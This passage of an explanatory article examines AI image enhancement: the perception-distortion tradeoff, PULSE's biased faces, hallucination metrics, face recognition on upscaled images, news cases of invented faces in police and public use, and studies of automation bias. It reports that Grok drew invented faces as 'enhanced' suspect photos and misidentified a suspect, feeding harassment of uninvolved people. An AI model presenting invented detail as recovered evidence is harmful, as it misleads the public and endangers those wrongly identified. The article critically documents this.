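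Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that this conflict arises with any measure of distortion, not just squared error. Distortion is the average difference from the true picture, and perceptual quality is how closely a tool's outputs, taken together, resemble real photographs. When the coarse picture doesn't determine the scene, the best possible tools can reduce distortion only by lowering perceptual quality, and vice versa.

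For squared error there is an exact formula, proved by Freirich and colleagues in 2021 and restated in *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026):

D(P) = D* + (P* − P)²

P is the distance between the tool's outputs and real pictures, so zero means the outputs are perfectly realistic. D(P) is the smallest possible error for a given P, D* is the error of the best blur, and P* is that blur's distance from real pictures. In the checkerboard example, calculated per pixel, D* is 3,600 and P* is 60. Setting P to 60, 30 and 0 gives the three errors in the table.

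Tools far from the limit can still improve in both sharpness and accuracy, so a new upscaler may be better than an old one in both. But sharpness alone is not evidence of accuracy. Blau and Michaeli point out that a program could achieve perfect perceptual quality by ignoring its input and returning random photographs.

Choosing the single most probable scene can also erase real detail. In one experiment, researchers assembled pictures from small squares, most with a handwritten digit and some blank, and added noise. A program then chose the most probable original for each square from a collection of about 54,000 digit images and 5,400 identical blanks. Before the program analyzed a square, a blank was therefore thousands of times more probable than any particular digit image. As the noise increased, blanks replaced more of the digits.

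### PULSE and the pixelated president

Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, gave up on recovering the true face and aimed for a realistic one. Their program, developed at Duke University, can turn a face of 16 × 16 pixels into one of 1,024 × 1,024, so each stored pixel becomes 4,096 new ones. It works by searching:

1. StyleGAN, an image generator that learned from photographs of faces, draws a random face.
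2. The program shrinks this face to 16 × 16 pixels and compares it with the input.
3. It adjusts the generator's settings to reduce the difference, and repeats the comparison 100 times, which takes about five seconds.

A successful search ends with a sharp face that almost exactly matches the input when shrunk. Many other faces also match it. Menon and colleagues started from different random faces and produced images of visibly different people that all shrink to the same coarse picture.

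PULSE's faces looked convincing. In a test with smaller images, 40 people rated them 3.60 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.74 for real photographs. The large PULSE faces scored higher than real photographs on an automatic measure of naturalness.

In June 2020, users of the published code found that it turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. A coarse picture doesn't separate skin colour from lighting well, so a pale face in dim light can match the same pixels as a darker face in bright light. Which one appears in the result then depends on the kinds of faces the generator tends to produce.

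Menon and colleagues looked for the cause of PULSE's racial bias. The program found a matching face for 79.2 per cent of Black people's photographs and 83.4 per cent of white people's, a difference they considered too small to be the main explanation. Starting the search from more random faces didn't help. They concluded that the bias probably came from StyleGAN, citing an analysis in which 72.6 per cent of the model's faces were white and 10.1 per cent were Black.

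### What each kind of enhancement can invent

People use the word "enhance" for very different operations.

| Operation | Where the new values come from | What can be false |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | The same rule for every stored pixel | No new objects, but noise can look like texture, and very bright or dark areas can lose detail |
| Interpolation | Neighbouring pixels (halfway between 100 and 140 it puts 120) | Soft edges and faint halos, but no new letters or facial features |
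| Combining video frames | Several recordings of the same scene | False edges or doubled detail if the program lines the frames up wrongly |
| Trained upscaler | The stored pixels and a prior | Texture, letters, facial features |
| Chatbot that redraws the picture | A prior, guided by the picture and the request | Anything, including parts that were already clear |

Combining frames can recover real information because each frame adds equations for the unknown pixels. For example, a row of four fine pixels across a light stripe on a dark wall might read (40, 160, 160, 40), where 40 is the wall's brightness. Each camera pixel averages two neighbours, so the first frame stores 100 and 100, a dim band twice as wide as the stripe. If the camera then moves sideways by one fine pixel, it averages each end pixel with the wall beside it and the two middle pixels with each other, and stores 40, 160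 and 40. Since the wall is 40, the end pixels must be 40 as well. The program can then calculate from the first frame that both middle pixels are 160, which recovers the stripe without assuming anything about stripes.

In real footage, people move, noise alters every pixel value, and the program has to estimate how far the camera shifted. Some video upscalers also add detail predicted from their training data, so using several frames doesn't guarantee that all the detail is real. A related approach is to average different photographs of one person. According to Biometric Update's *Academic researchers develop method for improving facial recognition accuracy*, psychologists found that both people and software recognised faces more accurately from several poor images combined than from a single one.

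Some blurs are reversible for the same reason. If a blurred picture keeps all its pixels, each pixel is an overlapping average of its neighbours, and software can partly undo the blur if it is given the method used. Video of a blurred face supplies still more equations. Identifying someone may not require reconstructing the face, because an investigator with 20 suspects can blur a portrait of each in the same way and see which fits best. Human rights workers used to teach that nobody can enhance what isn't there, but *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces So How Do We Protect People Now* (anlen and Ivens, 2026) asks whether the blurs that protect people in videos still work.

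Trained upscalers and chatbots can add detail that no frame contains. A chatbot's image generator usually produces a whole new picture and, unlike PULSE, doesn't have to check whether the result would match the original when shrunk. A court in Washington State excluded an AI-enhanced video in *Washington v. Puloka*, and AI-enhanced pictures spread online after the killings of Charlie Kirk and Alex Pretti.

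### The same problem in a medical scan

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures the strength of patterns of different widths in the image, from broad shading to fine stripes, and software calculates the picture from these measurements. A scan can skip some of the patterns to save time. The equation y = Ax + noise still applies, but A now describes this incomplete scan.

Suppose a row of four pixels should read (100, 100, 140, 100), where the 140 is a small bright lesion. The scan does not measure the finest pattern, in which brightness alternates from pixel to pixel. If the software sets that pattern to zero, it gets (90, 110, 130, 110), which also matches everything the scanner measured, but the lesion is now only 20 brighter than its neighbours instead of 40.

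A trained model fills the gap from its prior instead. It may restore the lesion's full contrast, make the lesion even fainter, or add a bright spot to healthy tissue. The software can check its picture against the measurements, as PULSE checks its faces against the coarse input, but this can't reveal an error in the skipped pattern. The other measurements still limit how far the picture can go wrong, because a real lesion affects many patterns at once. Blau and Michaeli cite medical imaging as a field where accuracy is key, so a slightly blurred scan may be better than a crisp one.

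### Measuring invented detail

Researchers call the enlargement of pictures super-resolution. They usually test it by shrinking good photographs, enlarging them again and comparing the results with the originals. Recent studies have used this test to measure hallucinated detail.

For *Hallucination Score* (2025), researchers at the University of Waterloo and Samsung gave GPT-4o small pictures, their enlargements and the originals, and asked it to rate each enlargement from 1 (severe hallucination) to 5 (little or none). GPT-4o's ratings differed from the average human rating about as much as individual people's ratings did. The false details in the enlargements included feathers on a stone and garbled text.

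Interpolation scored 4.67, the highest among the standard methods, but its blurred pictures had by far the worst score for visual quality. PASD, a generative upscaler, produced much better-looking pictures but scored only 2.54. Further training raised its score to 3.74 without making its pictures look worse, so developers can reduce the problem.

Under the rating, new texture doesn't count as a hallucination if a person wouldn't notice anything out of place. That rule is sensible for holiday photographs, but it is a limitation when a picture is used as evidence, because a believable scar added to a suspect's cheek might not be counted.

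In *VHA*, Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026) reduced 90 photographs from 512 × 512 to 128 × 128 pixels and restored them with six generative upscalers, producing 540 pictures. Two hundred people compared these enlargements with the originals and rated the changes in content, with about 20 ratings per picture.

The usual quality measures barely agreed with these ratings. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking and 0 means none, PSNR, which measures pixel accuracy, scored 0.16, and SSIM, which compares local structure, scored 0.01. In one example, PSNR favoured a restoration that had turned a building into a rock formation.

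The researchers' own method, VHA, uses a vision-language model to write questions and answers about the original, then measures how much less probable each answer becomes when the model receives the enlargement instead. Suppose the original shows a sign that reads "CAFE", and the probability of that answer falls from 80 to 10 per cent (invented figures). The change is

ln(0.80) − ln(0.10) = 2.08

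Questions about the original can miss an object that the upscaler added, so the method also writes questions about the enlargement and tests their answers on the original. The sum of the two average changes agreed with the human ratings at 0.62, and a faster model trained to predict that sum reached 0.66. That is much better than the usual measures but still leaves a lot of disagreement with the human ratings. VHA's judge is also a vision-language model, so it may misread pictures too.

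Both methods need a sharp original photograph. They can help someone choose an upscaler, but they can't identify the false details in an enhanced surveillance still, because no such original exists.

### Does enhancement help software match faces?

An enhanced face that is partly invented could still be useful if the tool made the real features easier for recognition software to process. Experiments give mixed results, and the gains are much larger on artificially damaged photographs.

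In *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025), enhancement raised recognition accuracy by 55.4 percentage points on photographs that the researchers had damaged with blur, noise and compression. In *Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models for Enhanced Face Super-Resolution* (2024), recognition software ranked the right person first for 27.0 per cent of low-resolution faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and for 45.6 to 52.8 per cent after upscaling.

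*CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (Das, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) used real footage from an indoor security camera. Face-recognition software had to match each of 1,581 poor images, showing 130 people, to a good photograph of the same person. Without enhancement, it matched 62.6 per cent correctly.

| Upscaler | As downloaded | After extra training on artificially damaged faces |
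|---|---|---|
| PiSA-SR | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| TSD-SR | 64.5% | 70.1% |
| RestoreFormer++ | 59.5% | 67.5% |
| CodeFormer | 57.7% | 59.2% |

Used as downloaded, two of the upscalers improved matching slightly and two made it worse. The best gain was 2.2 percentage points, or about 34 more correct matches among the 1,581 images. CodeFormer also failed to bring the expected improvement in a separate study by Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues, *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video*.

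Extra training helped more, but part of the gain may come from testing the upscalers on faces they were trained on. Das and colleagues report that they kept the people in the training and test sets separate, but their whole dataset has 223 people and they describe 223 folders of training images. Their conclusion that enhancement is a necessary step before recognition is stronger than these results support.

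Deciding which pictures to enhance can matter as much as the choice of tool. Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, tested line-ups in which software had to pick out a second photograph of a person from among five lookalikes. One tool turned the faces to the front, and CodeFormer then sharpened them. Using both tools on every line-up reduced the accuracy of ArcFace, a widely used recognition system, from 89.5 to 77.8 per cent. Accuracy rose to 92.8 per cent when the researchers used the tools only on line-ups that another program predicted would fail.

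Enhancing an image can also make a search miss a match that it would have found with the original. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026), a guidance document from NIST, the American standards agency, describes a search with a security camera image. The search found the person's mugshot using the original image, though with a low score. After a tool enlarged and sharpened the image, the mugshot no longer appeared among the candidates. The tool had changed the shape of the mouth and added detail and colour around the eyes and mouth.

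### Asking a chatbot for the hidden half of a face

Chatbots can also fill in parts of a face that are hidden in a photograph. In *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, Cooper and Farid (2026) collected photographs of 91 United States senators wearing medical masks. They asked ChatGPT and Gemini to draw the faces without the masks, then compared the results with the senators' official portraits.

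ArcFace scores the similarity of two faces from −1 to 1. Pairs of real photographs averaged 0.71 when they showed the same person and 0.04 when they showed different people. The senators' faces averaged 0.41 when unmasked by ChatGPT and 0.38 when unmasked by Gemini. The generated faces kept some information about the person, perhaps because the eyes and forehead were visible, but much less than a second photograph would contain. Photographs of these politicians may also have been in the models' training data, in which case the scores for an unknown person would be lower.

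A recognition system needs a threshold above which two faces count as a match. At a threshold that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100, the two recognition systems in the study failed to match 6 to 8 per cent of the unmasked faces to the right senator. A search of a million mugshots at this threshold would return about 10,000 strangers. At a stricter threshold, with one false match in a million, the systems missed 45 to 52 per cent of the senators, but they almost never missed a match between two real photographs of the same person.

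The drawings also varied from run to run. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask the same senator 100 times, and the similarity to the real face ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. Someone who keeps asking until a face looks familiar can end up with a picture that reflects their own suspicion. The test involved hidden features rather than blurred ones, so its error rates don't apply to ordinary sharpening, where the blurred image limits which faces are possible.

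### Does it help people?

A sharp picture may sway people more than it affects software, but few experiments have tested whether it helps people recognise anyone. In *Does Deep Learning-Based Super-Resolution Help Humans With Face Recognition?*, Velan, Fontani and colleagues (2022) asked more than 130 people to identify faces enlarged by either trained upscalers or simple interpolation. The faces from the trained upscalers clearly looked better, but they were not considerably easier to recognise.

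Three of the study's four authors, including first author Velan, worked at Amped Software, which makes forensic image software and so has a commercial interest in how investigators process pictures. The study also used upscalers from 2022 or earlier. Newer ones draw more convincing faces, but the perception-distortion trade-off gives no reason to expect those faces to be easier to identify correctly.

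## What has happened when AI-enhanced surveillance photos were used?

In the experiments on masked and blurred faces, the researchers knew whose face was in each picture. In a criminal investigation, people outside the case may not know this at first, so an enhanced picture can spread for days before there is a real face to compare it with. The cases below come from news reports, so they don't show how often enhanced pictures cause harm. A picture that nobody questioned, or that helped the police, might never have made the news.

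### The Charlie Kirk photographs

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a right-wing American activist, at Utah Valley University. The next day the FBI published two security camera photographs of a "person of interest" and asked the public for help. According to DW's *Fact check* (2025), the FBI published six images in all. Only one showed the man's face from the front, and he was wearing a cap and sunglasses.

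Users of X asked Grok to enhance the photographs. As PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* reports, Grok drew a different person. When one user asked for better quality, it produced a lookalike of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Local television journalists also compared the pictures, in FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*. Between them, the three outlets found these changes, which come from several AI pictures:

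| Detail | FBI photographs | AI versions |
|---|---|---|
| Shirt | A US flag with what looks like an eagle | A distorted flag, or a white patch with random shapes |
| Left wrist | No watch | A watch |
| Shoelaces | Apparently white | Black |
| Other people | Someone in a light shirt in front of the man | Someone in black trousers behind him |

Some of the AI pictures also carried a FOX 13 watermark, presumably because the tool had copied it from the original photograph. The station had not made or published these pictures.

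The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah posted one of the pictures on Facebook, with Grok's watermark, and called it a "much clearer image of the suspect". More than 1,000 people shared the post. The office later added a note that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced but refused to take it down, telling a commenter that deleting posts is "highly discouraged" for a government agency. According to *Computer, Enhance*, an essay in the newsletter *The Present Age*, a sergeant told television station KUTV that the sheriff had posted the picture "in an attempt to be helpful".

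By 12 September, Tyler Robinson, a 22-year-old from Utah, was in custody, and the authorities had published his mugshot. People compared the mugshot with Grok's picture and claimed that the FBI had the wrong man. One TikTok user pointed to real differences in the nose, lips and chin, but Grok had generated the face in its picture.

CBS News found 10 posts in which Grok also misidentified the suspect before the authorities named Robinson. Grok eventually described this as a mistake, but by then other posts with the wrong person's name and face were circulating on X.

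### "Unmasking" the agent who shot Renee Good

On 7 January 2026 an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good, aged 37, in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in the bystander videos, and X users asked Grok to remove it. In the PolitiFact fact-check *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, Tuquero (2026) traced the resulting pictures to frames from a single video in which the agent's face stays covered.

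The AI pictures differed. In one, the man pointed with one hand and held a phone in the other. In another he held the phone with both hands, and in another he smiled. Cooper and Farid saw similar variation when they repeatedly had ChatGPT unmask the same senator.

The pictures soon circulated with the name Steve Grove, and people targeted at least two men who had nothing to do with the shooting, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026). One was Steven Grove, a gun shop owner in Springfield, Missouri, who woke up to find his Facebook page under attack. He pointed out that he didn't work for ICE, wasn't in Minnesota and had 20 inches of hair. He said Meta then removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal. The other was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, which said it was monitoring what it believed to be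 a coordinated disinformation campaign.

Nobody has established where the name came from. Gizmodo reported that people appeared to be running the AI pictures through facial recognition and getting false matches, but it also suggested the name may have come from the newspaper's publisher. According to Tuquero, the gun-shop owner resembles the man in the AI pictures. That fits the facial-recognition explanation, but a chance resemblance could also have made an existing rumour more convincing.

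Reporters used public statements and a court filing, rather than the agent's face, to identify him as Jonathan Ross. Vice President JD Vance and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had both said that a car dragged the agent in an earlier incident in June 2025. The details Vance gave matched a federal court filing that named Ross. Federal officials had not confirmed the name when Tuquero and NPR published their reports.

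### The Alex Pretti still

On 24 January 2026 a Border Patrol agent shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, also in Minneapolis. Several bystanders filmed the shooting, but the footage of the decisive moment was blurry. Someone enhanced a frame with a tool that PolitiFact identified as Google's Gemini.

Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) compared the enhanced image with the genuine video. The general shapes mostly matched, but in the image a kneeling agent was missing his head and hands, a leg had merged with a gun on the ground, and the bottom of a man's boot looked something like a jagged rock or a muddy block of ice.

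Democratic Senator Dick Durbin showed the picture on the Senate floor on 29 January while condemning the killing. His spokesperson told Goldhamer and Chopra that staff hadn't realised until afterwards that the image had been "slightly edited", and that the office regretted the mistake (*'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate*, 2026).

Other people used the picture to argue that Pretti had been armed. Verified footage showed a phone in his right hand, but some users saw a weapon in the enhanced version. Raymond Thomas, a retired American general, shared the picture without a caption. Officials already disagreed about whether Pretti had threatened the officers with a gun. The Department of Homeland Security said he had approached them with a handgun, while local authorities said he was shot after officers had taken his legally registered firearm.

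The missing head was the more obvious error, but it had little to do with why the agents fired. The object in Pretti's hand was only a few pixels wide in a blurry frame, and a small change to it could seem to settle the dispute. Someone who checks an enhanced picture for glaring errors may therefore miss a smaller one that matters more.

*Computer, Enhance* describes two more altered images from the case. A video labelled "AI enhanced" purported to show an officer accidentally firing Pretti's gun, and drew 45 million views on Facebook. Fact-checkers at Lead Stories found that the AI tool had added a muzzle flash, smoke and sparks. The television network MS NOW also broadcast a portrait in which AI had given Pretti broader shoulders and a less pronounced nose. A spokesperson told the fact-checking site Snopes that the network had taken the portrait from the internet without knowing it had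 been altered.

### The Guthrie doorbell and pictures from a war

Nancy Guthrie, the 84-year-old mother of the American television presenter Savannah Guthrie, disappeared from her home near Tucson, Arizona, after the evening of 31 January 2026. On 10 February the FBI released doorbell camera footage of an armed figure at her front door. A ski mask hid the figure's face completely.

Users of X again asked Grok to remove the mask. One shared the face Grok drew and called it "better than nothing". Another had Grok add a keffiyeh, a Middle Eastern headscarf, to the figure. Others wanted the footage in colour, and one asked angrily why the police hadn't done this already. Colour could have misled people too, because a program that adds it has to guess the shade of a jacket or backpack.

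The published accounts of this episode are weaker than those of the earlier ones. The fullest, *Computer, Enhance*, is an opinion piece, and Tech Times (2026) gives a short summary that agrees with it. Neither reports that anyone was wrongly accused because of Grok's drawing.

The practice soon spread to war photographs. Dawn's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*, based on reporting by AFP, describes a sharp picture of an American pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. The scene was apparently genuine, and AFP found an earlier, blurry version. In the sharp version, which some media outlets published, the pilot had only four fingers on each hand. In another picture, an AI tool had made a modest fire near Erbil airport in Iraq look huge.

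### Pictures that the police edited themselves

Police forces have also altered their own pictures. In League City, Texas, officers used the AI features of a design platform to sharpen a blurry booking photograph of a woman accused of organised retail theft, then sent it out in a press release. According to Police1's *Texas police review AI use after edited mugshot draws scrutiny*, the department said it had not meant to change her appearance. It had no formal AI policy, but promised to review its practices and make sure that booking photographs were clear in the first place. Officers can retake a blurry photograph while the person is still there, which removes the reason for enhancing it.

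Police in Leesburg, Virginia, were more careful. A man had shown a tobacco shop clerk a gun, demanded money and run out. The best surveillance image was grainy, but from it and witness statements the police knew that he wore a Baltimore Ravens football sweatshirt with a "five" on it. They asked ChatGPT for a clearer picture of the clothing and cropped out the face before posting it. Their spokeswoman, Michele Bowman, told Kaplan in *Police use AI to highlight clothing of suspect* that they hoped someone would recognise the sweatshirt and that they wouldn't use the picture as evidence.

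The Leesburg police could check the most important parts of the drawing against the witness statements. If ChatGPT had turned the five into an eight, they could have noticed. They couldn't check details that neither the camera nor a witness had recorded clearly, such as the exact lettering, but a false detail on a sweatshirt is less likely than a false chin to bring suspicion on a particular person.

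Other edits changed objects. Police in New Zealand used AI on a blurry photograph of a recovered bass guitar, and the tool added the logo of Squier, a guitar brand. They later removed the Facebook post, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Cops admit using AI on pic posted to their Facebook*. This wasn't a surveillance photograph, but an owner might use a brand name to recognise stolen property.

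In August 2026, the Saline County Sheriff's Office in Arkansas used an AI tool to tidy the background of a photograph of seized drugs and cash. The tool removed some debris from a filing cabinet, but according to Putman, in *Ark. sheriff's office acknowledges AI edits to drug bust social media photo*, the edited picture also contained visible changes to the evidence on the table. Commenters asked whether the arrest was real, and the office had to insist that the seized items were real. Vancouver's police had met a similar reaction in June 2026, when they posted a picture of seized drugs and cash labelled "made with AI". Steacy (2026) reports in *Vancouver police explain 'made with AI' image of seized drugs, cash* that they deleted and replaced it.

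Police in Grosse Ile, Michigan, had a stronger reason to use AI. On 8 September 2026 they recovered a man's body from the Detroit River and couldn't identify him. WXYZ's *Grosse Ile police use AI-generated image to identify man* reports that they published an AI picture of him with his eyes open instead of photographs of the body. The police chief said the body showed no signs of decomposition and that AI had only opened the eyes. Officers could check this by comparing the rest of the face with clear photographs. The Arkansas case suggests they would need to, because a tool asked to change one part of a picture may change others.

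Sheriff Drew Robinson of Martin County, North Carolina, stopped using AI enhancement in September 2026. Investigators had used AI to clarify a blurry image connected with a break-in at the East Carolina Motor Speedway, and the office had posted the result. After people raised concerns, Robinson took the picture down and accepted full responsibility. He said the software isn't completely reliable and could misrepresent people, according to Public Radio East's *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*. His office now uses only unaltered images to identify suspects.

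### Does a clearer picture bring tips?

The police argument for enhancement is that few people will recognise anyone in a grainy still, so a clearer picture should bring more calls. The Leesburg police gave this reason openly, and the Utah sheriff seems to have had the same idea.

But more calls help only if enough of them are about the right person. Suppose, with invented figures, that the original photograph brings 50 calls and an enhanced one brings 500, but only 2 calls in each case are about the right person. The police would have to check 250 calls for each correct one, instead of 25. In the experiment by Velan and colleagues, described earlier, trained upscalers made faces look better but not considerably easier to recognise. An enhanced picture could therefore attract much more attention without bringing many more correct tips.

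An inaccurate AI picture could also discourage correct tips. Jim Bueermann, a former police chief who now heads the Future Policing Institute, told FOX 13 News that people might hesitate to call if the person they have in mind doesn't match the picture. He also rejected the comparison with a police sketch. A sketch is often inaccurate, but it is based on a witness's memory and looks like a drawing. A chin that Grok adds behind a ski mask is based on neither a witness's memory nor anything visible in the photo.

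None of the reports above describes a useful tip that came from an enhanced picture. This is only weak evidence against the practice, because several were published while the police were still asking for help. The reports also don't show that an enhanced picture delayed an arrest. Bueermann warned of wasted resources during the search for Kirk's killer, but Robinson was in custody within two days.

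The argument is most convincing when the police can check the picture against something else, as in Leesburg and Grosse Ile, and weakest when they have only a blurred or hidden face and want a clear one. Most of the documented harm also comes from cases of the second kind. A shop owner lost his Facebook account after the Minneapolis shooting, and the Grok pictures of Kirk's suspected killer led people to doubt a real mugshot.

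### Edited photographs in face recognition

An enhanced face can do further damage if someone uses it to search a database. Police were altering search photographs by hand before AI image generators were widely available. In April 2017, a camera in a New York pharmacy recorded a man reportedly stealing beer. His face was partly hidden and highly pixelated, and the New York Police Department's facial recognition system found no useful match. A detective thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so the detectives searched with clear photographs of Harrelson. They chose a candidate from the results, and the police eventually made an arrest for petty theft.

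Presentations by the department's face recognition unit described other methods:

- If a suspect's mouth was open, detectives could paste in closed lips from a photograph of someone else. In one example they found the lips by searching Google for a "Black Male Model".
- They could replace closed eyes with open ones from another picture.
- If half the face was hidden, they could mirror the visible half.
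- In one case they used an editing tool to create a left cheek and the entire chin.

Facial recognition software doesn't distinguish the recorded parts of an edited face from the added ones. If 60 per cent of a face comes from the camera and the rest from a model's photograph, the software can report a match with 95 per cent confidence. That figure measures how closely the edited picture matches a mugshot, not how likely the person in the mugshot is to be the suspect.

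Face recognition software can perform poorly when it is given only an approximate face, such as a police sketch. In a 2013 test, commercial software compared sketches with 10,000 photographs and listed the 200 best matches for each. The right person was on the list in 4.1 per cent of searches with one kind of sketch and 6.7 per cent with another. A list of 200 people chosen at random would include the right person 2 per cent of the time. Recognition software has improved greatly since then, but a better program can't recover a feature the artist got wrong.

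A generative tool can now make all of these edits at once, and it makes them harder to trace. A detective who pastes in a pair of lips knows they are false, but after an AI enhancement, nobody may know which parts of the face came from the camera. An officer who compares the candidates with the enhanced picture won't catch the error, because the search software chose them for their resemblance to that picture.

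It is unclear how common such searches are today. NDTV's *How Law Enforcement Is Using AI To Solve Crimes* lists enhancing blurry security footage among current police uses of AI, and reports that Delhi's police use facial recognition to identify suspects in crowds. It doesn't establish that officers run facial recognition on enhanced footage, the combination in NIST's example of the missed mugshot.

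### A false match and an invented face

Face recognition can also lead to a wrongful arrest when no part of the image is invented. In 2023 police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested Richard Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away. The key evidence against him was a software match between an image of the suspect and his photograph. The authorities later cleared him, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union against the police department and others. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* links the technology to more than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years.

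In Dillon's case, as reported, the camera had recorded the suspect and the database photograph was of Dillon. The error was treating them as the same man. An investigator could return to the surveillance image, compare it with Dillon more carefully, and check where he had been that day.

Facial recognition software can accurately match a person to a face that AI invented. If someone did find Steven Grove by searching with Grok's picture, the software may have worked as intended, since he does resemble the man Grok drew. Comparing the two faces more closely would only have made him seem more likely to be the agent. To catch the error, an investigator would have to discard the AI picture and return to the video, where a mask covers the agent's face. More accurate recognition software might have helped Dillon, but it would not have helped Grove.

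## Why do these errors go unnoticed?

Most of the errors described so far were found because somebody compared the output with something else, such as an agent's files, a second calculation of the comet's path or a mugshot. A person who has only the answer is less likely to notice an error, because a wrong answer looks like a right one and they may have no estimate of their own to compare it with. Long, fluent explanations can raise their confidence further. Checking also takes effort, and people have little reason to keep doing it when a tool is usually right.

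Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or despite contrary evidence. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite contradictory information, from omission errors, in which the clinician fails to act because the AI didn't suggest it. Prescribing a chatbot's wrong dose is a commission error, and missing a fracture because the AI report left it out is an omission error.

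Following correct advice is often sensible, so experimenters usually plant wrong advice and measure how many people accept it.

### Wrong answers look like right ones

Most of the answers that models invented about Hong and Quan's black pictures gave no sign of a problem, but a model's internal probabilities often give some indication that an answer is doubtful. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this information reaches the user.

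For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave the letter it chose, relative to the other options. They showed 122 people the questions with the models' answers and explanations, but not the probabilities, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They then paired right answers with wrong ones and calculated how often the right answer had received the higher confidence, which would be 50 per cent by guessing.

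| Model and type of question | Using the model's probabilities | Using people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75.1% | 58.9% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 74.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o (mini version), trivia | 78.1% | 59.2% |

People did only slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they also generally believed that the models were more accurate than they were.

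These models are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so only 50 to 63 per cent of the answers were right. The gap may differ for current models and everyday questions. But the results show that a written explanation can leave out most of what the model's own probabilities reveal about its reliability.

### Nothing to compare the answer with

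Someone who doesn't know an answer can avoid a mistake by admitting it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let everyone decline to answer.

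Some participants could also ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers used because it got nearly all of these questions wrong. Several stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the same questions correctly. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to bad advice but don't measure how often chatbots give it.

In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. The researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had prepared, and the figures were 44 and 3 per cent.

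The researchers then offered some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining. In one experiment they explained the payments only at the start, and in the next they repeated the explanation before every question.

| Payments | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
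| None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Explained once | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| None (next experiment) | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Repeated before each question | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

With these payments, answering is worthwhile only if

0.10 × p − 0.10 × (1 − p) > 0

where p is the chance of being right. That means p must be above 50 per cent. When the researchers explained the payments once, participants with the AI were right 17 per cent of the time and declined 2 per cent, so they lost about 6 cents per question on average. They would have done better to decline everything.

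Participants' average confidence was 73.5 with the AI and 37.7 without it. If those figures are percentages, people with the AI were right to answer, given how confident they were. They were wrong to believe the AI's advice, and the money did little to correct that.

In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like the summaries in search engines. Even with payments, people declined only 7 per cent of the questions, compared with 39 per cent without the AI.

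A person who asks about a picture they can't see has a similar problem. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had to choose the time of day in a photograph. It answered "noon", citing the shadows and a clock on a building, but the right answer was "afternoon". The explanation made sense, but it never gave the time on the clock, which would have settled the matter. A blind user can't easily check the photograph, so they can judge only whether the explanation makes sense.

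People also accept wrong answers that they could check in seconds. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is often wrong. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

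Many of the 1,372 participants in three experiments could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot raised people's confidence even when it had misled them. Across the experiments, people accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent of the time, according to Orland's Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*.

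Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting a chatbot's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but still decides what to calculate and what the result means. People who trusted AI more, or who scored lower on reasoning ability, were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers.

### Length, precision and fluency

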